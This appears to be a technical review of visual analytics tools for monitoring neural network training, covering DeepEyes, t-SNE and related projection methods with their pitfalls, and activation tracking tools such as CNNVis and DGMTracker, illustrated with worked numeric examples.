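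In this network, a filter with a low maximum may still be useful. Conv1 has no ReLU, so a filter could output −5 for vertical strokes and 0 for everything else. Its maximum would be zero, so it would look dead in the heatmap, but later layers could still use the difference. It would also keep receiving gradients, unlike the three dead filters in the earlier digit classifier example. One could check whether the network relies on such a filter by setting its output to zero and measuring the accuracy again, but Pezzotti and colleagues do not report such a test.

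### Maps of patches and filters

The heatmap shows how strongly a filter responds. To see what it responds to, the user requests an Input Map, a projection in which each point is a patch. DeepEyes positions the patches by the layer's input and marks them by its output. Two patches lie close together if their inputs are similar. For a Conv2 patch, the input is 500 numbers from Conv1 (20 filters at 25 positions). DeepEyes computes the map in seconds using HSNE, a hierarchical relative of t-SNE that members of the same group developed.

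Each point has the colour of its image's label, so a map of digits has ten colours. If the colours are mixed, the layer's input does not yet separate the digits. If they form separate clumps, much of the classification has already happened. The user can select points to see their patches, or choose a filter to see black circles sized by its activation. A filter whose large circles all lie in one region has specialized. The user can also display the strongest response of any filter to each patch, which reveals patches that no filter responds to strongly.

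The Filter Map shows the filters themselves as points and places those with similar responses close together. DeepEyes measures the similarity of two filters with the weighted Jaccard similarity. For each patch it takes the smaller of the two activations and the larger, adds up each kind over all patches, and divides:

similarity = sum of the smaller activations / sum of the larger activations

Here is an example with two filters and four patches.

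| Patch | Filter A | Filter B | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The similarity is 5/8, or 0.625. Scores range from 0, for two filters that never respond to the same patch, to 1, for two with identical activations. A tight group of filters suggests that several have learned nearly the same thing, so the layer may be too large.

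Perplexity does not depend on the strength of the response, but this measure does. Suppose a third filter has twice the activations of filter A: 8, 0, 4 and 2. It responds to the same patches in the same proportions, so it adds very little to the network. Yet its similarity to A is 7/14, or 0.5, which is lower than B's, even though B responds in a different pattern. Correlation, which an earlier system used for the same purpose, would be perfect for this pair. The Filter Map can therefore miss redundant filters that differ in scale.

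DeepEyes also adds up each filter's activations separately for each label. The colour of a filter's point shows the label with the largest total, and the point's size, again based on perplexity, shows how strongly the filter favours that label. If large points of the same colour are close together in a layer's map, the layer contains filters that are specific to that label.

### Shrinking the digit network

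Pezzotti and colleagues examined the Caffe digit network layer by layer. In Conv1's Input Map the ten colours were completely mixed, many filters were dead, and others responded across large parts of the map. In Conv2 the colours began to separate and each filter responded to a smaller region, so they concluded that Conv2 needed more filters than Conv1. Some patches activated no filter in either layer, but these were empty background and required no changes.

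The digits were well separated at FC1, and every point activated at least one FC1 filter. The Filter Map showed groups of filters for the various digits but none for 5, and a filter associated with 5 also responded strongly to 3. Pezzotti and colleagues took this as evidence that the network needed FC2 to finish the classification. They also found dead and duplicate filters in FC1. In FC2 each filter corresponded to a different digit, and the map showed which digits the network tended to confuse, such as 0 and 6.

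They then reduced Conv1 from 20 filters to 10 and FC1 from 500 to 100. After 2,000 updates, the original and smaller networks both had an accuracy of 98.2%. They don't report how many weights and multiplications this saved, but both can be calculated from the layer sizes that Caffe prints for the original network. The weight counts include biases, and the multiplications are those needed to classify one image.

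| Layer | Filters | Weights before | Weights after | Multiplications before | Multiplications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 20 → 10 | 520 | 260 | 288,000 | 144,000 |
| Conv2 | 50 | 25,050 | 12,550 | 1,600,000 | 800,000 |
| FC1 | 500 → 100 | 400,500 | 80,100 | 400,000 | 80,000 |
| FC2 | 10 | 5,010 | 1,010 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 431,080 | 93,920 | 2,293,000 | 1,025,000 |

The original total agrees with the 431,000 that *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Pool and colleagues, 2015) gives for this network. The smaller version has 337,160 (78%) fewer weights and needs 55% fewer multiplications. Shrinking FC1 accounts for 96% of the reduction in weights. Halving Conv1 removed few weights but accounts for about three quarters of the reduction in multiplications, because Conv2 applies each of its filters to every map it receives from Conv1.

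The accuracy figures are less conclusive. Caffe's standard recipe trains this network for 10,000 updates and reaches 98.97% in Caffe's tutorial. The comparison stopped after 2,000 updates, so the larger network might have scored higher than the smaller one with more training. Pezzotti and colleagues also report only one figure for each design, rounded to a tenth of a percentage point. On 10,000 images, two networks that both score 98.2% could differ by about nine mistakes, and another random start could easily change the result by as much.

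Still, the original network was surely oversized. Wen and colleagues used an automatic pruning method to cut Conv1 to 5 filters and Conv2 to 19 without raising the error. Fidle's digit classifier is smaller still, and it reached 98.74% in its longer run with layer sizes that its programmer simply chose. This makes the result weaker evidence for DeepEyes. If almost any reasonable reduction preserves the accuracy, somebody who picked 10 and 100 without using DeepEyes might have done as well. Pezzotti and colleagues did not train a version with arbitrary cuts for comparison.

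### Reusing a network to recognize styles

The second case concerns fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on a new task. AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, had learned to recognize 1,000 kinds of object. An example supplied with Caffe replaces AlexNet's last layer and retrains the network to recognize 20 photographic styles, such as "Romantic", "Vintage" and "Geometric Composition". The full run takes 100,000 updates and about seven hours on a graphics processor. Pezzotti and colleagues report an accuracy of 34.5%, while Caffe's page lists 39.16%.

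A designer would want to know which of the old filters are still useful for the new task. The first layer looked fine because it was stable and its filters responded consistently to features such as blue areas and vertical edges. In the fifth convolutional layer, the histogram showed that a growing number of patches activated no filter. The Input Map showed that these patches came largely from "Geometric Composition" images, which have large, uniform areas of colour. Pezzotti and colleagues attribute this to the original training set, which had no such images, so the network had never learned filters for them. They also found a face-detecting filter that had been useful for naming objects but did little to distinguish Romantic from Vintage photographs, since faces appear in both.

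This is probably the best illustration of what DeepEyes adds to an accuracy curve, because it connects a poor overall score with a particular layer and kind of image. But the diagnosis has weaknesses. Caffe's recipe deliberately makes the old layers learn very slowly, so the first layer could stay stable even if its filters didn't suit the new task. A pattern detector also has very little to respond to in a uniform area, whatever images the network was trained on before.

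The digit network also had patches that activated no filter, but Pezzotti and colleagues ignored them. They were right to treat the two cases differently, because the empty background of a digit carries hardly any information, whereas a flat area of colour may be what makes a photograph a geometric composition. DeepEyes can't make that distinction, so the user has to know what matters for the task. This is a reasonable argument for involving a person, but it also means that two users could reach opposite conclusions from the same map.

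Pezzotti and colleagues concluded that the fifth layer had to learn new patterns. This diagnosis is plausible, but they report no changes to the network based on it. They could have raised that layer's learning rate or added filters, then checked whether the network got better at recognizing geometric compositions.

### Removing a layer from a cancer detector

Pathologists count dividing cells, known as mitotic figures, to judge how aggressive a tumour is. The work is tedious, so Veta, van Diest and colleagues trained a convolutional network to do it (*Mitosis Counting in Breast Cancer*, 2016). The version that Pezzotti and colleagues analysed had four convolutional layers with 8, 16, 16 and 32 filters, a fully connected layer of 100 units, and a prediction layer of two units.

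Conv1 stabilized within 40 updates, and its filters had learned to separate dark areas from bright ones. The Input Map of the fully connected layer showed that mitotic figures and other images were already separate before they reached that layer, and the layer's filters also fell into two groups by label. Pezzotti and colleagues therefore judged the layer unnecessary and removed it. They connected the prediction layer directly to the last convolutional layer and trained the network again. Accuracy on the test set was still 95.9%.

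They then showed DeepEyes and their findings to Veta and colleagues, who said they had reached the same conclusion after several blind modifications of their network. Veta and colleagues thought such a system would help design networks for specific medical problems, and they particularly liked seeing image patches together with the filters' responses. They also noted that difficult images were easy to spot on the Input Map, so a designer could use it to decide what kinds of image to add to the training set.

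This agreement is the paper's best evidence that the displays can lead to a correct design decision. The people who knew the network best had already reached the same answer by another method, which also shows that they didn't need DeepEyes to find it. The system may have saved several rounds of training, but the size of the saving is unknown because nobody recorded how many rounds the blind search took or how long the visual analysis took.

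Accuracy is also a poor measure for this task. Veta and colleagues chose their detector's operating point with the Dice coefficient, which measures how far two sets of detections overlap. It is twice the number of objects the sets share, divided by the sum of their sizes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test images show a mitotic figure. One network misses 41 of the 50 and raises no false alarms, while another misses 5 and raises 36 false alarms. Both make 41 mistakes, so both have an accuracy of 95.9%, but their Dice coefficients are 0.31 and 0.69. Pezzotti and colleagues don't report the mix of images or the kinds of error, so the smaller detector may have been better or worse than the original at finding dividing cells.

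### Changing the next network

Both redesigns are examples of outer result control, because Pezzotti and colleagues looked at one network, changed the design and trained another. They suggest that a user could also remove useless filters from Conv1 and then continue the training, which would be inner result control, but they don't report trying this.

A person could have found the same dead filters and unnecessary layer after training, without live analysis, by using saved checkpoints and a sample of activations. Pezzotti and colleagues did not measure how much time live analysis saves or report how much the sampling and drawing slow down training.

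The evaluation consists of three demonstrations by the system's developers and comments from one outside group. There was no controlled user study, so nobody knows whether other people would find the same faults or read the maps correctly. There was also no comparison group of designers who had only the usual curves or a simple pruning program. Each redesign has a single accuracy figure, with no repeated runs to show how much it varies by chance. The cases show that experts who know the system can use it to find reasonable changes to a network, but not that it leads to better changes than other methods.

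Pezzotti and colleagues mention several technical limits. The maps give each label its own colour, which stops working when there are many labels, as with AlexNet's original 1,000 categories. Projections can misplace points, and DeepEyes offers no way to check for such errors. The system worked only with Caffe. The approach could extend to text or video, but that would require new displays. They also left for later its extension to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and to residual networks, whose connections can skip layers. Two years later, Pezzotti's doctoral thesis, *Dimensionality-Reduction Algorithms for Progressive Visual Analytics* (2019), reprinted the paper almost unchanged, with the same three cases and no new evaluation.

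## What do maps of a network's embeddings reveal during training, and when do they mislead?

The Input Map in DeepEyes is a projection, and most tools for looking inside a network offer something similar. Each embedding from the digit classifier's third layer has 100 activations, and two coordinates can't preserve all the distances between such embeddings, so what a person can safely read from the map depends on what the projection method preserves.

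In a linear projection, each map coordinate is a weighted sum of the 100 activations, with the same weights for every image. Principal component analysis (PCA), the best-known linear method, uses the weights that keep the points as spread out as possible. Pezzotti explains in his thesis that linear methods preserve large distances and give an idea of the main trends in the data. They can put very different images on top of each other, because two images may have the same two weighted sums even when their activations differ greatly.

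### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE gives priority to neighbourhoods. For each image, it turns the distances to all the other images into probabilities, with higher probabilities for closer images. Each of the others gets a weight of

exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

and its probability is its share of the total weight. If three other images lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and σ is 1, the weights are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, so the probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%.

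The width σ differs from image to image. The user sets a perplexity, which here means the effective number of neighbours, and 30 is a common choice. (In the example it is 1.7.) DeepEyes applies the same measure to activations. The program then widens or narrows σ for each image until the perplexity matches the setting. Finally, it combines the probabilities from A to B and from B to A into one value *p* for the pair.

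On the map, t-SNE computes a similar value *q* for each pair, based on 1 / (1 + distance²), which falls off much more slowly with distance. It then moves the points to make the *q* values match the *p* values as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

cost = sum over all pairs of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

A pair with a *p* of 0.10 and a *q* of only 0.01 adds 0.23 to the cost, so t-SNE heavily penalises separating close neighbours. With the values reversed, the pair adds −0.02. Placing dissimilar points close together is therefore penalised only indirectly, because all the *q* values must add up to one. Gradient descent lowers this cost by adjusting map positions, as it lowers the training loss by adjusting weights. Points that are too far apart on the map attract each other, and points that are too close repel each other.

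### Making the maps fast enough to explore

The 60,000 MNIST training images form 1.8 billion pairs. Barnes–Hut t-SNE, a faster version of t-SNE, considers only each image's nearest neighbours when it computes *p*, and treats each distant group of map points as a single point. When Pezzotti and colleagues ran it on the images' raw pixels, it still took 3,191 seconds (53 minutes) to find the neighbours before it could draw anything.

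The steerable version took 30 seconds when only 34% of its approximate neighbours were correct, and the finished map looked almost the same, because two similar images that lose their direct link usually still share a neighbour that holds them together. At 7% correct, the search took 13 seconds and the map looked different, but the digits still formed distinct clusters. The user can select a cluster to have the neighbours of its points computed exactly, and a movable lens shows which parts of the map are still approximate.

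*Hierarchical Stochastic Neighbor Embedding* (HSNE; Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2016), the method behind DeepEyes's maps, saves time by showing fewer points. It starts many short random walks from every data point, each moving from neighbour to neighbour. Points where many walks end lie in dense regions and become landmarks. Each landmark represents the points whose walks tend to reach it before any other landmark, and two landmarks count as similar if they represent many of the same points. Repeating the procedure on the landmarks produces successively smaller sets. The user starts with a map of the smallest set, selects a cluster, and gets a new map of the landmarks it represents in the next larger set.

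Pezzotti and colleagues applied HSNE to 100,000 images, each with 4,096 activations from AlexNet. Building the hierarchy took 92 seconds, and each map took a few seconds more. The top level had two clusters, which they labelled "Man-made" and "Nature" after looking at the images. The nature cluster split into groups such as insects, dogs and aquatic animals. On MNIST, the top-level map preserved individual neighbours less well than t-SNE. But when they zoomed in on only the sevens, HSNE preserved neighbours better than t-SNE had on the full dataset.

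These times are for fixed data. During training, every update changes the embeddings, so a hierarchy that takes a minute and a half to build is out of date by the time it is ready. DeepEyes avoids this problem by drawing maps only on request, for layers that look stable.

### Maps before and after training

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, made one of the most thorough studies of what such maps show. They used MNIST and two harder sets of small colour photographs, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes of object). For each dataset, they trained a convolutional network and a plain network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units. Then they drew t-SNE maps of the embeddings of 2,000 images and coloured the points by class.

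To measure how well the colours separate, they used the neighbourhood hit. For each point, this is the share of its six nearest neighbours on the map that belong to its class, and the map's score is the average over all points. If four of the six belong to its class, the point scores 67%.

Even with random weights, an untrained network unexpectedly kept the MNIST digits largely separate. A map of its last hidden layer had a neighbourhood hit of 83.78%, compared with 89.12% for the raw pixels. Training raised the figure to 98.36%. Clear clusters of digits early in a run may therefore reflect MNIST more than what the network has learned, and attributing them to training requires comparison with a map made before the first update. On SVHN, the untrained network scored only 20.94%, where chance would give about 10% for ten equally common classes.

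After training on SVHN, the plain network's first hidden layer scored 52.78% and its last scored 67%. Most of the trained networks also improved from early to late layers. On MNIST, though, the first hidden layer already separated the digits well, and the later layers mainly tightened the clusters.

Rauber and colleagues also argue that visual separation predicts accuracy. They don't report a correlation, but their figures for the last hidden layers of trained networks can be compared.

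| Network and images | Neighbourhood hit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, MNIST test | 98.36% | 99.15% |
| Convolutional, SVHN training | 93.83% | 99.9% |
| Convolutional, SVHN test | 85.02% | 93.76% |
| Plain, SVHN training | 71.43% | 81.65% |
| Plain, SVHN test | 67% | 77.38% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 test | 53.43% | 78.7% |

(The two SVHN test accuracies are for the whole test set, the others for the mapped images.) The two columns are in nearly the same order, so neighbourhood hit and accuracy are related, but too loosely for fine comparisons. For example, the CIFAR-10 network is slightly more accurate than the plain SVHN network on test images, although its neighbourhood hit is almost 14 points lower. Anyone with the labels needed to colour the map can also compute the accuracy directly.

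The maps are more useful for finding what accuracy can't show. On SVHN, each digit formed two clusters. When Rauber and colleagues selected the points and looked at the photographs, they found that one cluster had dark digits on light backgrounds and the other had light digits on dark backgrounds. They reasoned that the networks were needlessly learning this difference, so they converted the photographs to images of edges, which look alike in both cases, and trained again. The double clusters disappeared, and the plain network classified 1,030 more test images correctly (a gain of 3.96 percentage points), while the convolutional network classified 169 more correctly (0.65 points).

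This is a better demonstration than any of the redesigns in DeepEyes, because the map suggested a specific fault and the remedy measurably improved the network. The improvement doesn't quite prove the diagnosis, since the edge images also lack colour and shading, and other researchers had already found that normalizing the contrast of these photographs can help. The discovery also came from a finished network, so a live view wasn't necessary.

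Individual points can also reveal labeling errors. The convolutional network misclassified only two of the 2,000 SVHN training images, and one of them had the wrong label, though a list of errors would have led to the same image.

### The same embeddings on a different map

Following a network through training takes a series of maps, which can be hard to compare. t-SNE starts from random positions, and the function it minimizes depends only on the distances between map points, so one map can be rotated or flipped relative to the next even if the embeddings haven't changed. The table gives invented positions for three images on maps of two successive epochs.

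| Image | Epoch 5 | Epoch 6 | Apparent movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a four | (−3, 1) | (3, 1) | 6 |
| B, a nine | (−2, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 |
| C, a zero | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 6 |

The second map is a mirror image of the first. On both maps, A and B are 1 apart, A and C are 6.1 apart, and B and C are 5.1 apart. If the embeddings have not changed, both maps have exactly the same t-SNE loss, so neither is a better fit. But a viewer who switches from one to the other sees the zero cross the whole map, and may conclude that the network changed substantially during epoch 6.

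Software can undo a rotation or reflection by turning or flipping one map until it fits the other, but this doesn't work when clusters have been rearranged. If four well-separated clusters sit at the corners of a square and two adjacent ones trade places, no rotation or reflection restores the old layout, and the objective value may hardly differ. Rauber and colleagues note that t-SNE often moves whole clusters this way after small changes in the data.

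Rauber and colleagues tried starting each map from the positions on the previous one, but rejected this because each map then begins closer to a good solution than the one before, and the clusters appear to improve over time partly because t-SNE has run for longer. To compare layers, they started every map from the same initial layout. To compare epochs, they put the embeddings from all the epochs into a single projection. They used 2,000 images at six moments between epochs 0 and 100, which gave 12,000 points, and drew a line through each image's six points to show its path from a mixed centre outwards to its class.

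### Four ways to keep maps comparable

A joint projection removes accidental flips, but ordinary t-SNE does not use information about which points are the same image at different times. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) introduces M-PHATE, which does use this kind of information, though its points are the network's hidden units instead of images. M-PHATE describes each unit at each epoch by its activations on a fixed sample of images, rescaled so that only their pattern matters. It then links each unit to similar units in the same epoch and to itself in other epochs, and lays out the resulting graph according to how random walks spread through it.

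They tested M-PHATE on a digit classifier with 192 hidden units over 300 epochs, a map of 57,600 points. For each unit, they checked how many of its ten most similar units in the same epoch were also among its ten nearest on the map. M-PHATE preserved 26% of them and ordinary t-SNE 6%, which is about what random placement would achieve. The speed at which points moved on the M-PHATE map also followed changes in the validation loss closely, with a rank correlation of 0.81, against −0.04 for t-SNE. This makes M-PHATE a good guide to when the network was changing. But nearly three quarters of the closest neighbours within an epoch are still wrong, so nobody should conclude from this map alone that two particular units do the same job. (*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extends the method to recurrent networks.)

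*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) trains a second, smaller neural network to draw the map. One half of it converts a 512-number embedding into two coordinates, and the other half converts any two coordinates back into 512 numbers. To colour the background, the software uses the second half to reconstruct an embedding for each blank spot on the map, then runs the classifier on that embedding to get a class. Each class gets a coloured region, with white borders where the classifier's prediction is uncertain.

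For each new epoch, the mapping network starts from its previous weights, with a penalty for changing them. The penalty is larger when the images keep more of their nearest neighbours from one epoch to the next. If the average image keeps 12 of its 15 nearest neighbours, the program multiplies the squared change in the weights by 0.8. If it keeps only 3, the factor is 0.2, so the map can change more.

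Yang and colleagues measured whether images that kept their neighbours also stayed in place, using a correlation where −1 would be perfect. On the training images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the penalty improved the score from −0.291 to −0.626. But UMAP, another projection method, reached −0.622 when it also started from the previous epoch's solution, and the gap was similarly small on CIFAR-10. DeepVisualInsight was also slower to prepare on CIFAR-10, where its mapping network took 793 seconds to train, compared with 208 seconds for t-SNE, 50 for UMAP and less than one for PCA.

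In return, it shows individual images moving from one class's territory to another's. In one case, Yang and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels before training. Correctly labelled images moved into the territory of their class within the first few epochs. The mislabelled ones stayed in the territory of the class they resembled, and some moved to that of their false label only late in training, when the network was presumably memorizing them. In another case, they trained a network on images altered to fool it. Its accuracy on altered images rose from 51.3% to 68.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. The maps showed an ordinary test image drifting into the wrong territory along with the altered images around it, which illustrates how the trade-off can arise. Both cases follow a few selected points, and Yang and colleagues knew beforehand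 which labels were wrong. A user who didn't know could look for images that move late, but listing the images with the highest loss might work as well.

UMAP builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then looks for a layout that reproduces those links. *NeuroMapper* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant, AlignedUMAP, which computes the maps of all epochs together and discourages each image from moving far between adjacent epochs. It shows 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in each part of a larger network, and runs in a web browser with a slider for the epoch.

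Zhou and colleagues compared a well-fitted network with an overfitted one. Near the output, the well-fitted network had one clear cluster per class, whereas the overfitted one split classes into several pieces. They suggest this splitting means that the network distinguishes too finely between images of the same class. That may be so, but Rauber and colleagues' best network on SVHN also split every class in two, and it classified 93.76% of new images correctly. A split class is a reason to look at the images and the validation loss, but it is not enough to diagnose overfitting.

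All three methods make the maps smoother by design, so some of the stability a viewer sees comes from the method. If the constraint is too strong, it can hide a large change in the embeddings. Linear projections avoid this problem. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020), an article in the online journal Distill, uses them. A grand tour is an animation that turns smoothly through many linear projections of the same data, so that structure hidden from one angle can appear from another.

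With fixed weights, a linear map changes only if the embeddings do. If a coordinate is 0.6 times one activation plus 0.8 times another, an image with activations 2 and 1 lies at 2.0. If the second activation grows to 1.1, the point moves to 2.08. The weights must stay fixed because PCA recomputed at each epoch can also flip its axes. The drawback is that any single view of 100 or 512 dimensions leaves most of them out, and the viewer has to remember what the other angles looked like.

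These differences matter for live analysis. M-PHATE and AlignedUMAP use all the epochs at once, so they suit recorded runs. Zhou and colleagues were still working on a version that runs alongside training. DeepVisualInsight needs only the previous epoch, but the digit classifier could finish training several times while waiting for a map that takes 13 minutes. A fixed linear projection takes almost no computation and could be redrawn after every update.

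### False clusters and meaningless gaps

People often misread the gaps between clusters on a t-SNE map. t-SNE weights neighbors with a Gaussian of width σ, so an image ten σ away gets a weight of exp(−50), and one twenty σ away gets exp(−200). Both weights are practically zero, so doubling a cluster's distance in the embedding at this range has almost no effect on the map. If the fours are closer to the nines than to the zeros on a map, this may reflect the embeddings or just the points' starting positions.

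The other misreading is to judge a cluster's density by how compact it looks. If all the distances within a cluster double, the program doubles σ to keep the perplexity the same, and every probability stays the same. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore look equally compact. Someone who expects the clusters to tighten as the network learns could miss the change entirely.

The clusters themselves can also be false. At a perplexity of 5, Barnes–Hut t-SNE links each image to only about 15 others, so small chance concentrations in an even cloud of points can become separate clumps. A higher perplexity may merge them again. Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that different starting positions can make some of the outliers on their maps appear or vanish. A clump whose points share a class colour is more credible than an uncoloured one, because t-SNE doesn't use the labels and can group points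 by class only if the embeddings do.

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026; first version 2025) examine how often people overlook these limits. They reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that use projections and sorted the uses into seven tasks. Drawing on earlier benchmarks and user studies, they judge t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but unsuitable for comparing densities, comparing distances between points or between clusters, and assessing how well classes separate. In 44% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for choosing their method.

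Their judgement about classes is a problem for much of the work on training, because people usually look for class separation on these maps. It counts against using the neighbourhood hit to measure a network, but not against the discovery of light and dark digits, which relied on finding clusters. It also undermines advice like that on a Utrecht University project page presenting the MNIST paths from Rauber and colleagues' study. The page recommends training more on fours because they separate less clearly than other digits. Rauber and colleagues warn that poor separation on a map doesn't necessarily mean that a class is hard to recognize. The network's accuracy on fours would show whether it has trouble recognizing them.

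Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use projections and eight who study them. They conclude that misuse persists mainly because users know too little about the methods, and that papers warning of the problem have had little effect. Some of the users regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". Variants of UMAP such as densMAP and UMATO are better for some purposes because they represent density and larger distances more faithfully.

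### Checking a map before acting on it

A quality measure can show how well the map preserves each image's neighbours. For each image, the program finds the 15 nearest neighbours in the embedding and the 15 nearest on the map, and counts how many appear in both lists. If nine do, the image scores 0.6. Colouring the points by score shows the user which regions to distrust. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, 2020) presents an interactive tool that does this kind of check for t-SNE and also lets the user examine densities, distances and the effect of the settings.

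The neighbourhood hit, which Rauber and colleagues use to measure the quality of their maps, does not reliably show whether a map is faithful to the original data. *Classes are Not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) points out that such measures assume each class forms a separate cluster in that data. Early in training, the classes often don't. If a network still confuses fours with nines, a faithful map should mix them, and it would get a low neighbourhood hit as a result. Rauber and colleagues also go too far when they write that patterns in a high-quality projection are actually present in the data, because a map can preserve every point's neighbours and still have meaningless gaps.

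In DeepEyes and HSNE, linked views let the user select points and see the images behind them. Without the photographs, the double clusters in SVHN would have remained unexplained. But people can easily find an explanation for any group of images, even one that formed by accident. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that scientists use projections both to form hypotheses and to confirm them, in ways that can lead to spurious interpretations. Maps are much safer for forming hypotheses than for confirming them, and *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises testing any insight from UMAP by experiment.

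A pattern on the map is often easy to check because the original embeddings are still available. Suppose the sevens form two clumps on a map of the digit classifier, and the images suggest that one clump contains sevens with a crossbar. The user can compare the distances between sevens in the original 100 activations. If two sevens from the same clump are 4 apart on average and two from different clumps are 9 apart, the division is real. If the second figure is 4.3, the map has probably exaggerated a slight difference. The user can also check by redrawing the map with other starting positions and perplexities. Even a real division may not matter, so before collecting more crossed sevens, the user should see whether the network makes more mistakes on them.

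A viewer can check movement over time the same way, by counting how many of each image's 15 nearest neighbours in the embedding stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. In the mirrored example all 15 would stay the same, so the viewer would know that the projection caused the zero's movement across the map.

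## What have other systems found by following weights, gradients and activations over time?

A map of embeddings shows how a network groups its images, but not which weight or unit made a training run fail. Other systems look for the cause by plotting the network's weights, gradients and activations directly.

### A stuck network in a single snapshot

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, which examines one saved state of a network rather than its history. It groups units that respond similarly to each class of image and draws the connections between groups. The user can colour these connections by weight or by how much the weights have recently changed.

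One expert used CNNVis to examine a classifier whose loss had stopped falling far too early after he replaced its final activation function and loss function. He saw that the weights were barely changing and that most were negative. Each convolutional layer received only zeros and positive numbers from the ReLUs before it, so the negative weights produced mostly negative totals, which the next ReLUs turned into zeros. The share of units with zero output grew from layer to layer, and such units don't learn. The expert added batch normalization, which rescales a layer's totals so that they are no longer mostly negative. The retrained network had an error of 9.43% on CIFAR-10.

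The retraining shows the remedy worked, but it is weaker evidence for the diagnosis. The original classifier was never stuck and had an error of 11.33%, so batch normalization may well have helped in other ways too. A snapshot also can't show whether the weights started out mostly negative or became so during training, which matters when choosing between different starting weights and a lower learning rate.

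All the experts wanted to connect CNNVis to live training. Pezzotti and colleagues argued that this was not possible because its displays took hours of preprocessing. They also doubted that grouping units by class is informative in early layers, where a filter for round shapes may respond to both eyes and portholes.

### Choosing which lines to draw

Many of the same researchers then built DGMTracker, which follows a whole training run but works only on recorded data. *Analyzing the Training Processes of Deep Generative Models* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a tool for explaining failures in generative networks, which learn to produce new images similar to their training images. The user picks a suspicious moment on the loss curve and sees each layer's highest, average and lowest activation in the ten snapshots before and after it. The user can then open a layer to see its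 individual activations, gradients or weights plotted as lines over time.

When each weight is drawn as a line, even a small layer has too many lines to read. The first layer of one network had 1,728 weights, and DGMTracker drew 5% of them, or about 86. A random sample of that size would have a 95% chance of leaving out any particular weight, including one that went wrong.

DGMTracker therefore uses a form of blue-noise sampling, a computer graphics technique that spreads samples evenly. It divides each line into segments, one per time step, and groups the segments by slope. It repeatedly picks the line that best fills the groups still short of samples, but rejects any line too close to one already chosen. The distance between two lines is the average distance between the midpoints of their matching segments.

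Suppose a chosen line has ten segments. One candidate runs 1 unit above it throughout, so its average distance is 1. Another follows it for nine segments and then jumps, putting the last midpoint 50 units away, so its average distance is 5. If the minimum distance is 2, DGMTracker keeps the second line and rejects the first. Over 1,000 segments, however, the same jump would give an average distance of only 0.05, so a brief fault may be left out of the sample unless the user selects a shorter period.

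Once the user selects an odd unit, DGMTracker calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to it:

contribution = weight × activation / sum of all such products

If three inputs have activations of 2, 1 and 4 and weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, the products are 1, 1 and 8, so the third input contributes 80% of the total. Repeating this layer by layer leads back to a region of the input image. DGMTracker also estimates the influence of the next layer, which affects a unit's weights through the gradients. The shares are hard to interpret when positive and negative products nearly cancel. For example, products of 8 and −7.9 add up to 0.1, so their shares are 8,000% and −7,900%.

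### From an undefined loss to its cause

DGMTracker's best case concerns a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a set of random numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The first half of the network outputs a mean and a variance for each number, and the program draws the number from the corresponding bell curve. The expert trained a network with about 220,000 weights on CIFAR-10. Its loss always became NaN between updates 10,000 and 30,000, depending on the random start. NaN means "not a number" and is the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero.

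Liu and colleagues mention coding errors, numerical instability and unsuitable network designs as possible causes of this symptom. A high learning rate or a strange image could also produce it. The table lists what a user might expect to see for four of these causes.

| Possible cause | Likely signs before the failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Normal values until one operation returns NaN | Replay the last updates one operation at a time |
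| Learning rate too high | Weights grow in many layers over many updates | Go back to a checkpoint and lower the rate |
| Unusual image | Activations jump for that image only | Replace the image and train again |
| A step that magnifies its input | A moderate rise before the step, a huge one after it | Replace the step, keep the data and train again |

In the recorded run, the loss spiked at update 24,384 and became NaN at update 24,397. At the spike, activations jumped in one of the layers that draw the random numbers. The expert traced the jump to the convolutional layer that supplied the logarithm of the variance. This layer had about two million activations, so he combined them into one line per channel and image. All the lines that jumped belonged to one image with a bright green background, and the contribution display linked the largest activation to that background.

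These observations suggested that the green image was to blame. The expert replaced it with an ordinary one and trained again, but the run failed at around update 300,000. This time the trigger was an image of a plane against a blue sky, so the green image was not the whole cause. It probably contributed, since the failure came much later without it, but this was only one rerun.

The expert then investigated why the network was so sensitive to such images. The convolutional layer output a number *y*, and the network used *e*^*y* as the variance, which is always positive but grows extremely fast. He replaced the exponential with the softplus function, ln(1 + *e*^*y*), which is also always positive.

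| *y* | Variance with *e*^*y* | Variance with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 148 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 485,165,195 | 20.00 |

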